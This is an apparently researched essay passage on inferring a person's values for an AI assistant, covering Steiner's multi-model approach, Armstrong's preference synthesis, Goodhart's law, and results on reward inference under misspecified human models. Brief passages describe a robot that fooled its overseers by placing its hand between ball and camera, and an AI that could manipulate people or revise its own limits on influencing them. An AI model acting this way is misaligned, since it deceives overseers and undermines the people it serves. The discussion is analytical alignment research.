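Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't narrow the choice to one, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states, including the parts it leaves out, and in combining several independent tests. It would also help to test explanations in new situations. For example, an account of Ana's value signals that fits her gym evenings should also fit her choices about food, work and friends. Each requirement would rule out some explanations, but nobody has shown that together they leave only one.

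Méloux and colleagues also suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if people only want to predict or control a system. Ana's assistant needs more than prediction or control, because it would pursue opposite goals under the two mirror-image accounts of her.

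## Keeping many models and asking how people want to be modelled

Evidence from inside Ana's head would rule out some models of her, but would probably leave more than one. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of his *Reducing Goodhart* series, Steiner argues that if complete knowledge of a brain still allows several readings of what its owner wants, developers are wrong to look for her one true set of values, and an AI has to learn values without assuming that such a set exists. Such an AI would keep many models of Ana and consider how she wants people and machines to describe her when deciding how much weight to give each one.

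### Wants in small models

Steiner points out that "I like dancing" and "I like tasting sugar" rely on different models of the speaker. The first model divides her day into activities such as dancing, playing computer games and taking the bus, which anyone can tell apart by watching her for a few seconds. The second divides her experience into brief sensations, such as touching sandpaper or stretching her back, and includes little of the world beyond her skin. It can't represent a liking for dancing because it has no category for dancing.

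Both likings can be competent preferences, since assuming them helps to predict her, but neither model is meant to explain her whole life. Steiner imagines something like ten thousand overlapping models of one person, whereas people who divide a mind into "subagents" usually imagine a couple of dozen. Some models would contain parts that bargain with each other, as Ana's drives to train and to rest might, but many would just describe simple regularities.

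Preferences from different models can conflict, and Steiner thinks this is almost unavoidable. A player can understand the whole of noughts and crosses, so her preferences about it don't conflict. Nobody can understand a whole galaxy, so people apply simple preferences to the parts they do understand, and these preferences can conflict over the rest.

An assistant could correctly infer that Ana likes both sugar and dancing and still combine the two badly. If sugar gives her the most pleasure per minute, the assistant might arrange for her to stay home eating sweets and never dance again. Steiner also imagines an AI that settles every close moral question by choosing the answer that leads to more paperclips. Because the questions are close, it is hard to say which answer is wrong, but most people would object to the method.

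### Preferences about being modelled

Objections like these express meta-preferences, which are preferences about how an AI infers, weighs or models a person's preferences. Ana has a meta-preference if she wants her assistant to treat her missed Thursdays as lapses. Steiner thinks an AI needs meta-preferences as soon as it compares two plans, because it has to decide how detailed its model of the person should be. In the most detailed model, the person wants to do whatever she does, or to obey the laws of physics, and hardly anyone would accept that as a description of what they want.

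An AI would have to infer meta-preferences from words and actions, like any other preference. Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, considers a smoker who wants to quit. Wanting to quit may mean that he would take a pill to stop smoking, or that he has certain feelings and ways of talking about it. It may also mean that, if he were training a very capable AI, he would try to change its code so it didn't count smoking among his real preferences. Steiner sees a common pattern in these actions but no common essence.

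What people say about their own preferences can also conflict with what they choose. Someone might complain about smoking for years and then refuse a pill that would help him quit. An AI that relied on his complaints would help him quit, while one that relied on his choices would buy him cigarettes. Meta-preferences are therefore as underdetermined as other preferences, so an AI can't treat them as a fixed standard for settling everything else.

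### Feeding preferences back into the choice of model

Steiner proposes a loop. The AI starts with some rule for choosing models of Ana, such as favouring those that are most useful for their size. From the best models, it infers what she wants, including how she wants to be modelled. It then adjusts the rule to reflect those wants and repeats the process.

Suppose the assistant starts with the model in which Ana only wants to be fit and every evening on the sofa is a mistake. It also knows that she complains to her friends about apps that nag her, tells them a free evening is part of a good week, and thanks one of them for holding her to a promise to train. The assistant infers that she doesn't want it to treat all rest as a mistake, and gives more weight to the model with two drives. That model makes better sense of her Sunday promises, so the assistant starts helping her keep them. It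 repeats this process of inferring how she wants to be modelled and reweighting the models until another round changes almost nothing.

The resulting model may not be the one that predicts best. Steiner distinguishes the AI's most accurate model of the world, which is best for planning, from its most human-centred one, which is best for respecting people's opinions about how to model them. The assistant could use a physiological model to predict that Ana will faint if she trains without lunch, and use the model she accepts to judge that she doesn't want to faint. It would then still take her wants into account even after the physiological model had become better at prediction than the agential one. The assistant still has to connect the two models, because it must recognise a certain fall in blood pressure as fainting. As an alternative, Steiner suggests finding the structure that people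 prefer inside the most accurate model.

Steiner gives an earlier argument for this separation in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. He says human values appear only in a narrow range of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics, while training for prediction alone pushes an AI towards lower levels. A commenter replies that an AI with a good lower-level model could express people's values in that model's terms. Steiner answers that the level affects how a want extends to new situations. Wanting to be healthy and wanting one's organs in a certain state may lead to the same choices now. With better technology, someone who wants to be healthy might happily become a cyborg, while someone who wants those particular organs would refuse.

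### Where the models agree

Newton's mechanics works well until speeds approach a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and physicists know not to use it beyond that. One could attach a similar warning to each model of a person. Steiner develops another option, which is to compare many models and call the situations where they broadly agree their *domain of validity*. The more the models disagree, the less the AI should trust them.

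The models need to agree about what the person wants, not only about what the person will do. Suppose Ana wants to be fit in one model, to feel well in another, and to look fit to her friends in a third. All three imply that she would like an ordinary week of training and sleep. They disagree about whether she would want a treatment that gave her an athlete's figure but left her breathless on the stairs, so the treatment is outside their domain of validity, even if all three predict that she would accept it.

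Steiner thinks people have a meta-preference for staying inside the domain where the models work. He doubts that a wonderful future lies among the strange situations outside it, because the notion of human preferences breaks down there. A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* points out that every option may be unfamiliar, since the future differs from the past and people want AI to invent new technologies. A rule against unfamiliar situations would then be useless. An assistant could still choose the option on which the models disagree least, but it might then turn down a new medicine that Ana would later be glad to have.

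### Goodhart's law without true values

In the usual form of Goodhart's law, the measure is a proxy for some goal, and optimising the proxy tends to break the link between them. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* explains that a correlation between the two does not show whether the goal will keep improving as the pressure to raise the proxy increases. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe efforts to distinguish cases where optimising a proxy helps an unknown intended goal from cases where it does harm. Both papers treat the goal as separate from the proxy, so one could in principle compare the two.

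Steiner's version replaces the proxy with one model of a person's wants, and the goal with other reasonable models, especially those that people find obvious when they talk about themselves. Optimising for one model then tends to make it diverge from the others. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, had described four ways a proxy can fail, and Steiner restates his arguments in these terms. The table applies the idea to invented cases.

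| Type of failure | Usual form | Restated for Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest proxy scores are partly due to error | The plan that one model rates highest owes part of its rating to a quirk of that model |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in situations where the old link fails | The plan for maximum fitness is unlike any week Ana has lived, and the other models reject it |
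| Causal | Changing the proxy leaves the goal unchanged | Tying Ana's phone to a dog raises her step count, which satisfies only the model that counts steps |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | The gym company learns which contracts one model favours and writes its offers to match |

In easy cases, such as that of the dolphin trainers, the choice of version makes no difference. In harder cases, Steiner's version has the advantage that an AI can compare its models with each other even if no true values exist to compare them with.

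A commenter on the series argues that the usual version doesn't depend on true values existing. It assumes them to show that proxies fail even in the best case, so if there are no true values, the problem remains and may get worse. Steiner replies that he wants a way to say that an AI has gone wrong without judging it by a unique standard. His version provides a way to do this, but it can only be as good as the set of models. If every model leaves out Ana's wish to make peace with her sister, a plan that ruins her chance of doing so may score well on all of them, and comparing the models won't reveal the problem.

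### Nine models against one

To show what might lead an AI outside the domain of validity, Steiner imagines one searching for the best possible meal. The AI has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. Suppose all ten models rate an ordinary meal 8. The AI's choice depends on how it combines the ratings.

| Rule | Strange meal | Ordinary meal | Choice |
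|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101.8 | 8 | Strange |
| Highest rating | 1,000 | 8 | Strange |
| Median | 2 | 8 | Ordinary |
| Lowest rating | 2 | 8 | Ordinary |
| Number of models that prefer the meal | 1 | 9 | Ordinary |
| Mean, counting ratings above 10 as 10 | 2.8 | 8 | Ordinary |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −197.6 | 8 | Ordinary |

Giving the tenth model less weight hardly helps an AI that uses the mean. If that model has a share w of the total weight, the strange meal's average is 2 + 998w, which is more than 8 whenever w is above about 0.6 percent, so the AI would still serve the strange meal if w were only 1 percent. An AI that searches through enough meals is also likely to find one that some model rates absurdly high.

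If exactly one of the ten models were true and the AI didn't know which, it would normally average their ratings, provided they shared a scale. A 10 percent chance of a meal rated 1,000 could then justify choosing a dinner that would probably be bad. Steiner rejects this reasoning because he thinks there is no single true model. He would give pessimistic ratings more weight than optimistic ones, or lower an option's score when the models disagree. This reflects his own meta-preference that an AI not act on one model's extremely high rating when the situation makes no sense under other reasonable models.

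Even someone who believes in a true model could be cautious here, since a rating of 1,000 out of 10 suggests that the model is broken. But cautious rules can give different results. Suppose nine models rate a peanut curry 9, and the tenth, the only one that includes Ana's allergy, rates it −1,000. The median is 9, so the curry beats the ordinary meal, and it also wins a majority vote. It loses if the AI uses the mean, which is −91.9, or the lowest rating. But if the AI always uses the lowest rating, one badly built model could rule out every meal. The AI needs some basis for choosing among these rules, and Steiner again treats this as a question about meta-preferences.

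### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that the same behaviour can fit contradictory wants, has a more detailed plan for combining preferences. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis, and the AI does most of the inference. The result is a utility function for one person at roughly one moment.

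Armstrong starts from *partial preferences*, each of which compares situations that differ in one respect within a person's own mental model. For example, someone might prefer being rich to being poor, or avoid an alley for fear of a mugging. He acknowledges that counting such features of the mind as preferences is a normative assumption. The approach avoids his result about behaviour because it relies on what happens inside the person, but it requires a way to identify mental models in a brain and work out what their parts refer to.

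The synthesis then has four main steps:

1. The AI collects the partial preferences that the person has, or would have if someone asked her a short hypothetical question. Long questions might create the preferences they were supposed to reveal.
2. It weights each one by its intensity, with less weight for extreme and unfamiliar situations.
3. It groups similar preferences and extends them to situations the person never considered.
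4. It uses her meta-preferences to adjust the weights, and adds up the results.

Suppose Ana's wish to be fit has a weight of 4, her wish to rest has 5, and her fear of looking lazy has 3. Fitness and fear together favour training by 7 to 5. But Ana would rather not act out of fear of what others think, and this meta-preference reduces the weight of the fear to 0.5, so rest outweighs training by 5 to 4.5.

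Armstrong and Steiner both think an AI has to construct a person's values, since she doesn't already have a finished set. But Armstrong wants the process to end in one utility function, because he expects such functions to remain stable when an AI modifies itself. Steiner puts more emphasis on learning the whole structure of the models and doesn't build a utility function. Armstrong also orders meta-preferences so that each refers only to preferences below it, while Steiner allows them to affect the process that infers them.

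There are many ways to carry out each step, and Armstrong hopes the choice won't matter much. He imagines an AI that ends all close relationships because they sometimes cause pain. Most people's partial preferences are clearly against total loneliness, and a capable AI would know this, so even a rough synthesis should exclude that outcome. Armstrong later told a reader who questioned the argument that it concerns an AI approximating an ideal synthesis. The argument therefore helps only if that ideal is a good definition of what people want.

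Steiner thinks the agenda depends too much on hand-designed parts. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features and reasoning steps, and then much larger models with almost no such features worked better. He also objects that people often give advice about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI followed it. This objection also applies to his own loop, because the loop gives people's opinions about modelling so much influence.

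In the comments, a reader suggests that the AI list every reasonable way of extending a person's preferences, find cases where these disagree, and ask her about those cases. Steiner doubts that people's answers would be reliable, because they contradict themselves about unfamiliar moral questions and often haven't thought about them for long. Asking would still work for many questions about Ana's choices, such as whether a missed Thursday was a lapse.

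### Where the loop starts and ends

Steiner accepts that the result of his loop depends on where it starts. Someone has to tell the AI to learn human values rather than, for example, those of evolution, and that instruction already works like a meta-preference.

The starting weights could matter as much. Suppose the assistant gives the fitness model a weight of 60 percent and the model with two drives 40 percent. Ana often says, "I really should go more." She is asking for a push under the fitness model, but expressing guilt that she would like to lose under the other. The assistant could take her words as support for whichever model it already favours. If each round squares the odds between the two, the fitness model's share rises from 60 percent to 69, 84, 96 and then more than 99. If it had started at 40 percent, it would have fallen towards zero just as quickly on the same evidence. More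 varied evidence might lead to the same result from both starting points, but nobody has shown that it would.

Steiner compares a person who revises her own preferences to water running downhill. The water may settle in a nearby lake, which stands for someone still human and perhaps a little more consistent, or it may reach the ocean, where many different people would end up alike and keep nothing of who they had been. The lake sounds better, but a person can also change in a sudden jump, which makes it hard to say what counts as near. Steiner hopes a richer representation could turn such jumps into smooth paths, much as neural networks can change one face into another through a series of recognisable faces.

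### Comparing wants between models

Steiner lists comparing wants across ontologies as an unsolved problem. Ana's liking for dancing and her liking for sugar come from models that divide the world differently, and neither model specifies how to weigh one against the other. The ten models in the meal example share a scale only because the example assumes one.

Rescaling each model so that the worst available meal scores 0 and the best scores 1 solves the problem with the strange meal but hides the danger of the peanut curry. With the strange meal and the ordinary one, the means become 0.1 and 0.9, so even the mean now favours the ordinary meal. With the ordinary meal and the curry, though, the curry gets 0.9 and the ordinary meal 0.1, because rescaling makes a slight preference for curry in nine models count as much, in each, as a dangerous allergy in the tenth.

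Armstrong suggests using people's own mental exchange rates between their wants where possible. That is reasonable for familiar trade-offs, such as Ana's frequent choice between an evening out and something sweet at home. It helps less with wants she has never had to weigh against each other.

### Circular reasoning and manipulation

The AI needs Ana's meta-preferences to choose a model of her, but it needs a model of her to infer those meta-preferences. *Goodhart: Endgame* describes this as self-referential but acceptable. The loop can still be informative if new evidence can overturn its conclusions, just as scientists use instruments to test the theories the instruments depend on.

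Ana may also have preferences about her meta-preferences, and so on, with no obvious place to stop. One response is to look for a set of preferences that a person holding them would approve of at every level. Steiner prefers to treat the higher levels as corrections that quickly become small. If each correction were half the size of the one before, all of them together would add up to no more than twice the first. He hasn't shown that the corrections from human meta-preferences shrink like this.

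Manipulation is a more serious danger. According to *conditional meta preferences*, people often want to adopt a philosophical position if they hear a very convincing argument for it. An AI could meet that condition by writing the argument itself. Armstrong's agenda would count a conditional preference only if a short stream of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, could meet its condition. He also wants to remove any incentive for the AI to influence what it learns.

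Yet he expects people to resist when an AI tells them what they really prefer, even if the synthesis is good, so he suggests involving them in building it. He also raises the possibility that an AI with a safe synthesis could subtly manipulate them into accepting it. A reader objects that they would trust the AI less if they found out about the manipulation. Ana's assistant could respect a meta-preference against manipulation, but if it were willing to manipulate her, it could change that meta-preference too. Its developers would therefore need to restrict how it may influence her and prevent the loop from revising those restrictions.

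### What Steiner has not formalised

When a reader asked whether *Reducing Goodhart* formalises the loop, Steiner said that it doesn't, and that any formula he could write at that stage would hide the hard problems in terms such as a measure of how much a model resembles an agent, or a function that compares plans across ontologies. His list of open questions also includes how an AI should turn people's meta-preferences into changes to its own learning procedure.

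Steiner uses the idea of keeping thousands of separate models to judge other designs, though he doesn't expect engineers to build that many models. He asks whether a design responds to a broad range of values, lets people express meta-preferences about how they are modelled, avoids pushing the world into unfamiliar states and prevents obvious harm. Close human supervision is good at preventing obvious harm as long as people understand what the AI is doing. But in one experiment, people training a robot to pick up a ball mistakenly approved when it only put its hand between the ball and the camera. Limits on side effects help keep the world familiar, but give people only a few settings for expressing their meta-preferences. An AI that imitated human thought would do better on both values and meta-preferences, though it might become less human as developers made it more capable.

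## Do the rival models disagree where an AI would act?

An assistant that keeps several models of Ana has a problem only when they lead to different actions. If every reasonable model leads to nearly the same action, the assistant's developers can use whichever one predicts best without settling what she truly wants. But if the models lead to different actions once an AI starts to change her life, choosing the wrong one could seriously harm her.

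### Same prediction, different advice

Models can disagree about what Ana will do. When her gym closes for repairs, for example, the calendar model and the agential model make different predictions, and an observer can wait to see which is right. Models can also disagree about what she wants, even when their predictions are the same.

Suppose three models all predict that Ana will miss two in five of her Thursday sessions, but each gives a different reason. In the first, she doesn't want to go very much. In the second, she falsely believes that one session makes no difference. In the third, she has lapses that she regrets. The table gives invented values for four things an assistant could do, compared with leaving her alone.

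| Action | Weak want | False belief | Lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell her what one session does for her | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Ask a friend to collect her | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Take money from her for each missed Thursday | −8 | −2 | 7 |

If the assistant can only give information, the choice of model hardly matters, because telling her is never worse than leaving her alone. Once it can fine her, the models disagree sharply. All three might correctly predict that the fines would bring her to the gym every Thursday, so her perfect attendance afterwards wouldn't show whether the assistant had helped or harmed her.

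### Why the models might mostly agree

People care about far more than they show in their behaviour. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he doesn't want one there. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), he calls predicting such wants the *value generalisation problem*. He thinks an AI can solve it because people do so easily. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten things almost everyone wants, such as health.

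On this view, an observer can infer a person's wants from her other wants as well as from her actions. The value she places on an outcome is its worth to her in itself, plus the value she expects it to add through its effects on other outcomes. Suppose Ana learns that a stretching class would reduce her risk of a knee injury this year from 20 to 5 percent, and avoiding an injury is worth 40 points to her. She should then value the class at 0.15 × 40, or 6 points, although she has never been to one. An AI would probably recommend the class whether it modeled her as training for fitness, for company or for her looks, because an injury would interfere with each of those aims.

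De Font-Reaulx expects the same reasoning to cover unprecedented catastrophes, which would damage nearly everything people care about. This is a strong argument that sensible models agree about what to avoid, but it gives less reason to expect agreement about what to aim for. An observer has to infer Ana's goal from the means she chooses, and the same means can serve many goals. De Font-Reaulx infers from a woman's flu vaccination that she wants to avoid flu, but she may only want to keep a job that requires the vaccine.

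Inferences about what a person wants also depend on what he believes. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes it barely affects his health. A model of what he wants now and a model of what he would want if he knew the facts can predict the same purchases but imply different answers about whether an AI should help him smoke, a question De Font-Reaulx leaves open.

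People seem to agree about what someone will choose once they know what that person wants. In a check on the *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether language models generalise deep values or shallow preferences, participants read about a user's task and which of two values the user preferred. They then predicted which of two options the user would choose, and gave the expected answer in 182 of 200 trials, or 91 percent. But an observer of Ana isn't told which value she prefers and has to find that out.

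Language models have had more trouble working out which of a person's many wants applies. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models given a user's profile could pick which of two responses suited the user. The best models were right more than 99 percent of the time when the profile contained only the relevant values and style preferences, but less than 75 percent of the time with the full profile. Newer models may do better, but choosing between two pieces of text is much easier than deciding how to change someone's life.

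### Learning a person's biases with her wants

An early experiment shows that an AI can predict people well and still advise them badly. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) wanted an AI to learn how people plan instead of assuming that they plan well. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An AI that attributed the missed deadline to impatience instead of bad forecasting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

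The researchers simulated twelve demonstrators that moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares added or subtracted points. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or underconfident. Six also made random errors. The AI inferred the value of each square from 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then calculated how many of the available points someone would earn by planning perfectly with those inferred values.

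On average, an AI that assumed the demonstrator planned perfectly earned 67 percent of the available points, and one that assumed noisy rationality (better actions are more likely, but mistakes happen) earned 80 percent. An AI that learned the demonstrator's planner together with the rewards earned 86 percent, as long as the learned planner started out close to rational. When the AI first saw 7,000 examples with known rewards, it earned about 90 percent.

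Without the rational starting point, the result was only 2.6 percent. It was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards had little to do with the demonstrator the AI was watching. Yet this version best predicted what demonstrators would do when the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards the same. The table shows the results for the perfect demonstrator.

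| How the AI modelled the planner | Actions predicted correctly on new grids | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with no rational starting point | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned, starting close to rational | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact model of rational planning | 25.7% | 98.1% |

Shah and colleagues point out that several actions are often equally good, which makes exact prediction difficult and may partly explain the low figure in the last row. Even so, anyone who picked the method with the best predictions would have picked the one that learned least about what the demonstrator wanted. The demonstrators were simulations in a very simple world, but that meant the researchers knew their true rewards, which nobody knows for Ana.

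A bias can make a person's wants easier to infer. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), there is a dangerous hole near two rewards of different sizes. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one the person prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more from the optimist.

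### When small errors stay small

No one will ever have a perfect model of how Ana plans, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct conclusions about what she wants. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that it sometimes doesn't in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. However small the error in the observer's model, there is some possible person for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They construct such a person by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions the observer recorded, and they consider this unlikely in practice.

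Their good news requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making an option more rewarding must never make the person less likely to choose it. If θ* stands for the numbers that describe the true reward and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then

expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the observer's model of it, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving D halves the limit on the error, so work on better models of people pays off. Hong and colleagues admit that the condition fails in some simple navigation problems. It might also fail for Ana, if caring more about her fitness made her so anxious about it that she avoided the gym.

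They also had ten volunteers play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were skilled would look for the pad in the wrong place. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then changed the observer's model in steps from a near-perfect pilot towards this program. The inferred position became more accurate as the model became more like the program, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model could ruin the result. But the observer had to infer only one number, and the game set the players' goal.

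*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which errors about how a person chooses still let an observer draw correct conclusions about what she wants. Suppose the observer uses the standard noisy-rational model but Ana follows some other rule. The observer will still identify her best actions correctly if she takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. If the observer is wrong only about how noisy her choices are, the observer will also rank all her possible policies correctly.

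An observer who assumes that Ana chooses perfectly has no such protection. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, an AI that assumed perfect planning earned 87.3 percent of the points after watching a perfect demonstrator, but only 8.5 percent after watching one that made random errors.

### When small errors reverse the advice

An observer can misread Ana's preference if she takes her best action slightly less than half the time. Suppose she trains on 55 percent of her free Thursdays. A noisy-rational observer infers that she slightly prefers training. If a stressful job lowers the figure to 45 percent, the same observer infers that she slightly prefers to rest. An assistant that imitates her would change its plans for one Thursday in ten, but an assistant that optimises for the inferred preference would switch from sending her to train every week to never sending her.

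This matters a great deal if Ana badly wants to train but an almost equally strong temptation holds her back, and hardly at all if she really is almost indifferent. Her attendance could be the same in both cases.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small change in observed behaviour can correspond to the largest possible error in the reward. Their measure rescales all rewards to the same size before comparing them, so reversing a very slight preference counts as a complete reversal. Their proof relies on rewards close to indifference, which they say may be rare and suggest excluding. But their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that fixing the overall size of the reward function isn't enough, because large rewards can also cancel out.

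The guarantees above apply only while the AI acts in the same circumstances in which it watched Ana, and an AI that improves her life will change them. Suppose that after training she wakes up energised half the time and sore half the time, and that an evening at home is worth 2 points to her. Four different sets of wants make training worth 3 points on average, so all four are consistent with her choosing to go. The last three columns show what training is worth as the share of energised mornings rises.

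| Value of waking energised | Value of waking sore | 50% energised | 51% energised | 100% energised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 3.06 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 2.94 | 0 |
| 603 | −597 | 3 | 15 | 603 |
| −597 | 603 | 3 | −9 | −597 |

In the second row, she likes feeling sore, perhaps because it means she has worked hard. An assistant that finds a way to prevent soreness should send her to the gym if the first row is right and keep her at home if the second is. If the assistant only raises the share of energised mornings to 51 percent, the first two rows still lead to the same advice, but the last two lead to opposite advice.

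The same effect can occur when the AI discounts the future differently from Ana. The gains and losses that potential shaping adds to a reward function cancel only if the AI uses her exact discount factor. If hers is γ and the AI's is γ′, each later visit to a state s leaves (γ − γ′)Φ(s) uncancelled. With γ = 0.90, γ′ = 0.89 and a Φ of 1,000 for being unfit, each unfit week gains 10 points, which would outweigh a want that gives her 5 points for each fit week. Skalse and Abate add that published estimates of human discount rates vary considerably.

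They conclude that even the slightest error about the discount factor, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can produce a reward almost unrelated to the true one. They criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. A reward of 0.01 for training is very close to a reward of −0.01, but maximising the first means training and maximising the second means not training. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true.

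The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the reward itself because they accept that nobody can bound the harm in an unknown new environment. For any small mistake in the reward, some set of circumstances will magnify it. Skalse and Abate show that an observer can't guarantee against such failures, but they don't show that the failures are common. The extreme wants in the last two rows of the table are implausible for anyone. If an observer ruled them out, small changes in Ana's circumstances would lead to only small errors, and Skalse and Abate suggest a similar restriction on the possible rewards. But it is hard to do this without excluding what Ana truly wants, and her behaviour can't show which wants to rule out.

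### What the person thinks the AI did

Asking people to rate what an AI does adds evidence, but their ratings depend on what they believe it did. Evaluators approved of a robot hand in front of a ball because they thought it was holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling these beliefs and attributing the approval to what the evaluators thought they saw. The AI would then learn that people like it to grasp the ball.

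Suppose Ana rates training plans by two features, fitness gained and strain on her joints. She believes one plan gives her three units of fitness with no strain, and rates it 6, so a unit of fitness is worth 2 to her. She believes another gives one unit of each, and rates it −3, so a unit of strain is worth −5. If the first plan really causes two units of strain, its true value to her is 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4. An assistant that relied on her rating of 6 would keep giving her the first plan, though she wouldn't want it if she knew about the strain.

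Without the second rating, the assistant couldn't tell how much Ana minds strain, because she would never have rated a plan that she thought would strain her joints. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the combinations of features that people believe they are rating vary enough to determine the value of every combination that can occur.

Their basic method requires the AI to know which features a person cares about and what she believed each time. They also assume the values of the features add up and that she can express the total as a number. They relax the first requirement by allowing a model whose features translate into hers, and suggest building one from a large pretrained AI model. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether anyone could build such a model accurately enough.

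### Asking and acting cautiously

In the example of the missed Thursdays, an assistant that considers the three models equally likely should tell Ana what one session does for her. This averages 1.67 points, compared with 1.33 for asking the friend and −1 for the fines. It also harms her under none of the models, so it is the cautious choice. Her response would help show which model is right, because she would come more often if a false belief had been keeping her away, but probably not if her want is weak.

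But the cautious choice, information, is worth only 1 point to Ana if her problem is lapses, while the fines are worth 7. An assistant that knew which model was right would average 3.67 points, so there is much to gain by asking her.

Her answer is useful only if it is fairly reliable. Suppose she gives the right explanation with probability q and otherwise gives one of the two wrong ones at random. If the assistant fines her when she mentions lapses and gives information otherwise, it averages (11 − 13(1 − q))/3 points. This is better than always giving information only if q is above about 54 percent. Members' forecasts of their own visits are wrong by a factor of two, so her answer may not be that reliable. The assistant could do better by treating her answer as evidence and fining her only when other evidence also points to lapses.

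Skalse and Abate recommend similar precautions for any inferred reward: examining it carefully, combining behaviour with other data, and planning for the possibility that it is wrong. These measures should help most with actions that are easy to reverse, because Ana can correct the assistant before it does much harm. They help less when she can't tell that something has gone wrong, or when the action changes what she will say about it later.

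### An experiment to settle the question

None of the experiments described here compares what several models would do for real people with what those people later think of the results. Shah and colleagues knew the true rewards because they had invented the demonstrators, and the game set the goal for the Lunar Lander players.

A direct test could start with 200 volunteers. Researchers would record their choices about exercise, food, work and free time for three months, then fit several models to some of each person's choices. They would keep only models that predict the person's remaining choices about equally well, so that differences in accuracy could not explain disagreements between the models. Each volunteer would then face 20 new situations, such as an offer of free coaching or a change in working hours. Each model would choose an action for the volunteer's assistant, and if the models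 disagreed, the researchers would pick one of the actions at random and carry it out. The volunteers would judge the results after a week and again after six months, without knowing which model had chosen the action.

The rate of disagreement would show how often the choice of model matters, and the judgments would show how much. If two models disagreed in 5 percent of the 4,000 situations, or 200, each would decide about 100 of them. With approval near 50 percent, the true difference in approval between the models would have to be at least about 20 percentage points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The researchers should start with reminders and gradually let the assistant do more, because agreement about reminders is little evidence of agreement about larger actions.

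If the models rarely disagreed, or if people were equally happy with the results when they did, underdetermination would matter little for assistants of that kind. If people approved of some models' results much more than others', even though the models predicted equally well, developers would need something other than prediction to choose between them. However, the experiment could not ethically include drastic or irreversible changes, where the theory gives the most reason to expect the models to disagree.

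The test also relies on several assumptions. Someone has to decide which models to include, and would presumably leave out the one in which Ana wants the opposite of everything she does. The volunteers have to understand what the assistant did and what would have happened otherwise. Most importantly, the test treats a person's later judgment as the standard for what she wanted. Six months of fines might turn Ana into a keen runner who is glad of them, even though she would have refused them when she joined the study. A model that predicted her later approval would do well in the test, and the researchers would have to decide beforehand whether that should count in the model's favor.

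## Is the right model a matter of fact or of values?

Before running such an experiment, the researchers would have to decide whether being glad of the fines later counts as having wanted them. More data might not settle this, and philosophers disagree about why. Some think Ana either wanted the fines or didn't, and the researchers only lack evidence. Others think several answers can remain equally good even with all the evidence, so somebody has to choose.

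### Wants as states to discover

Realists about wants hold that one account of what a person wants is true, whether or not anyone can find out which. The usual version today is representationalism, the view that a belief or desire is a state in the person's head that represents something and guides what she does. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that probably most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some form of it.

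The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a strong form of the view that the right model is a matter of fact. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains his position with a program that prints a row of bars, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, and then scatters random errors over the page. The bars are still roughly visible, and the code shows that the program made perfect bars before it added the errors. On Fodor's view, Ana's wants are like the perfect bars. They exist as sentence-like structures in her brain, but slips and misperceptions partly hide them from someone observing her evenings.

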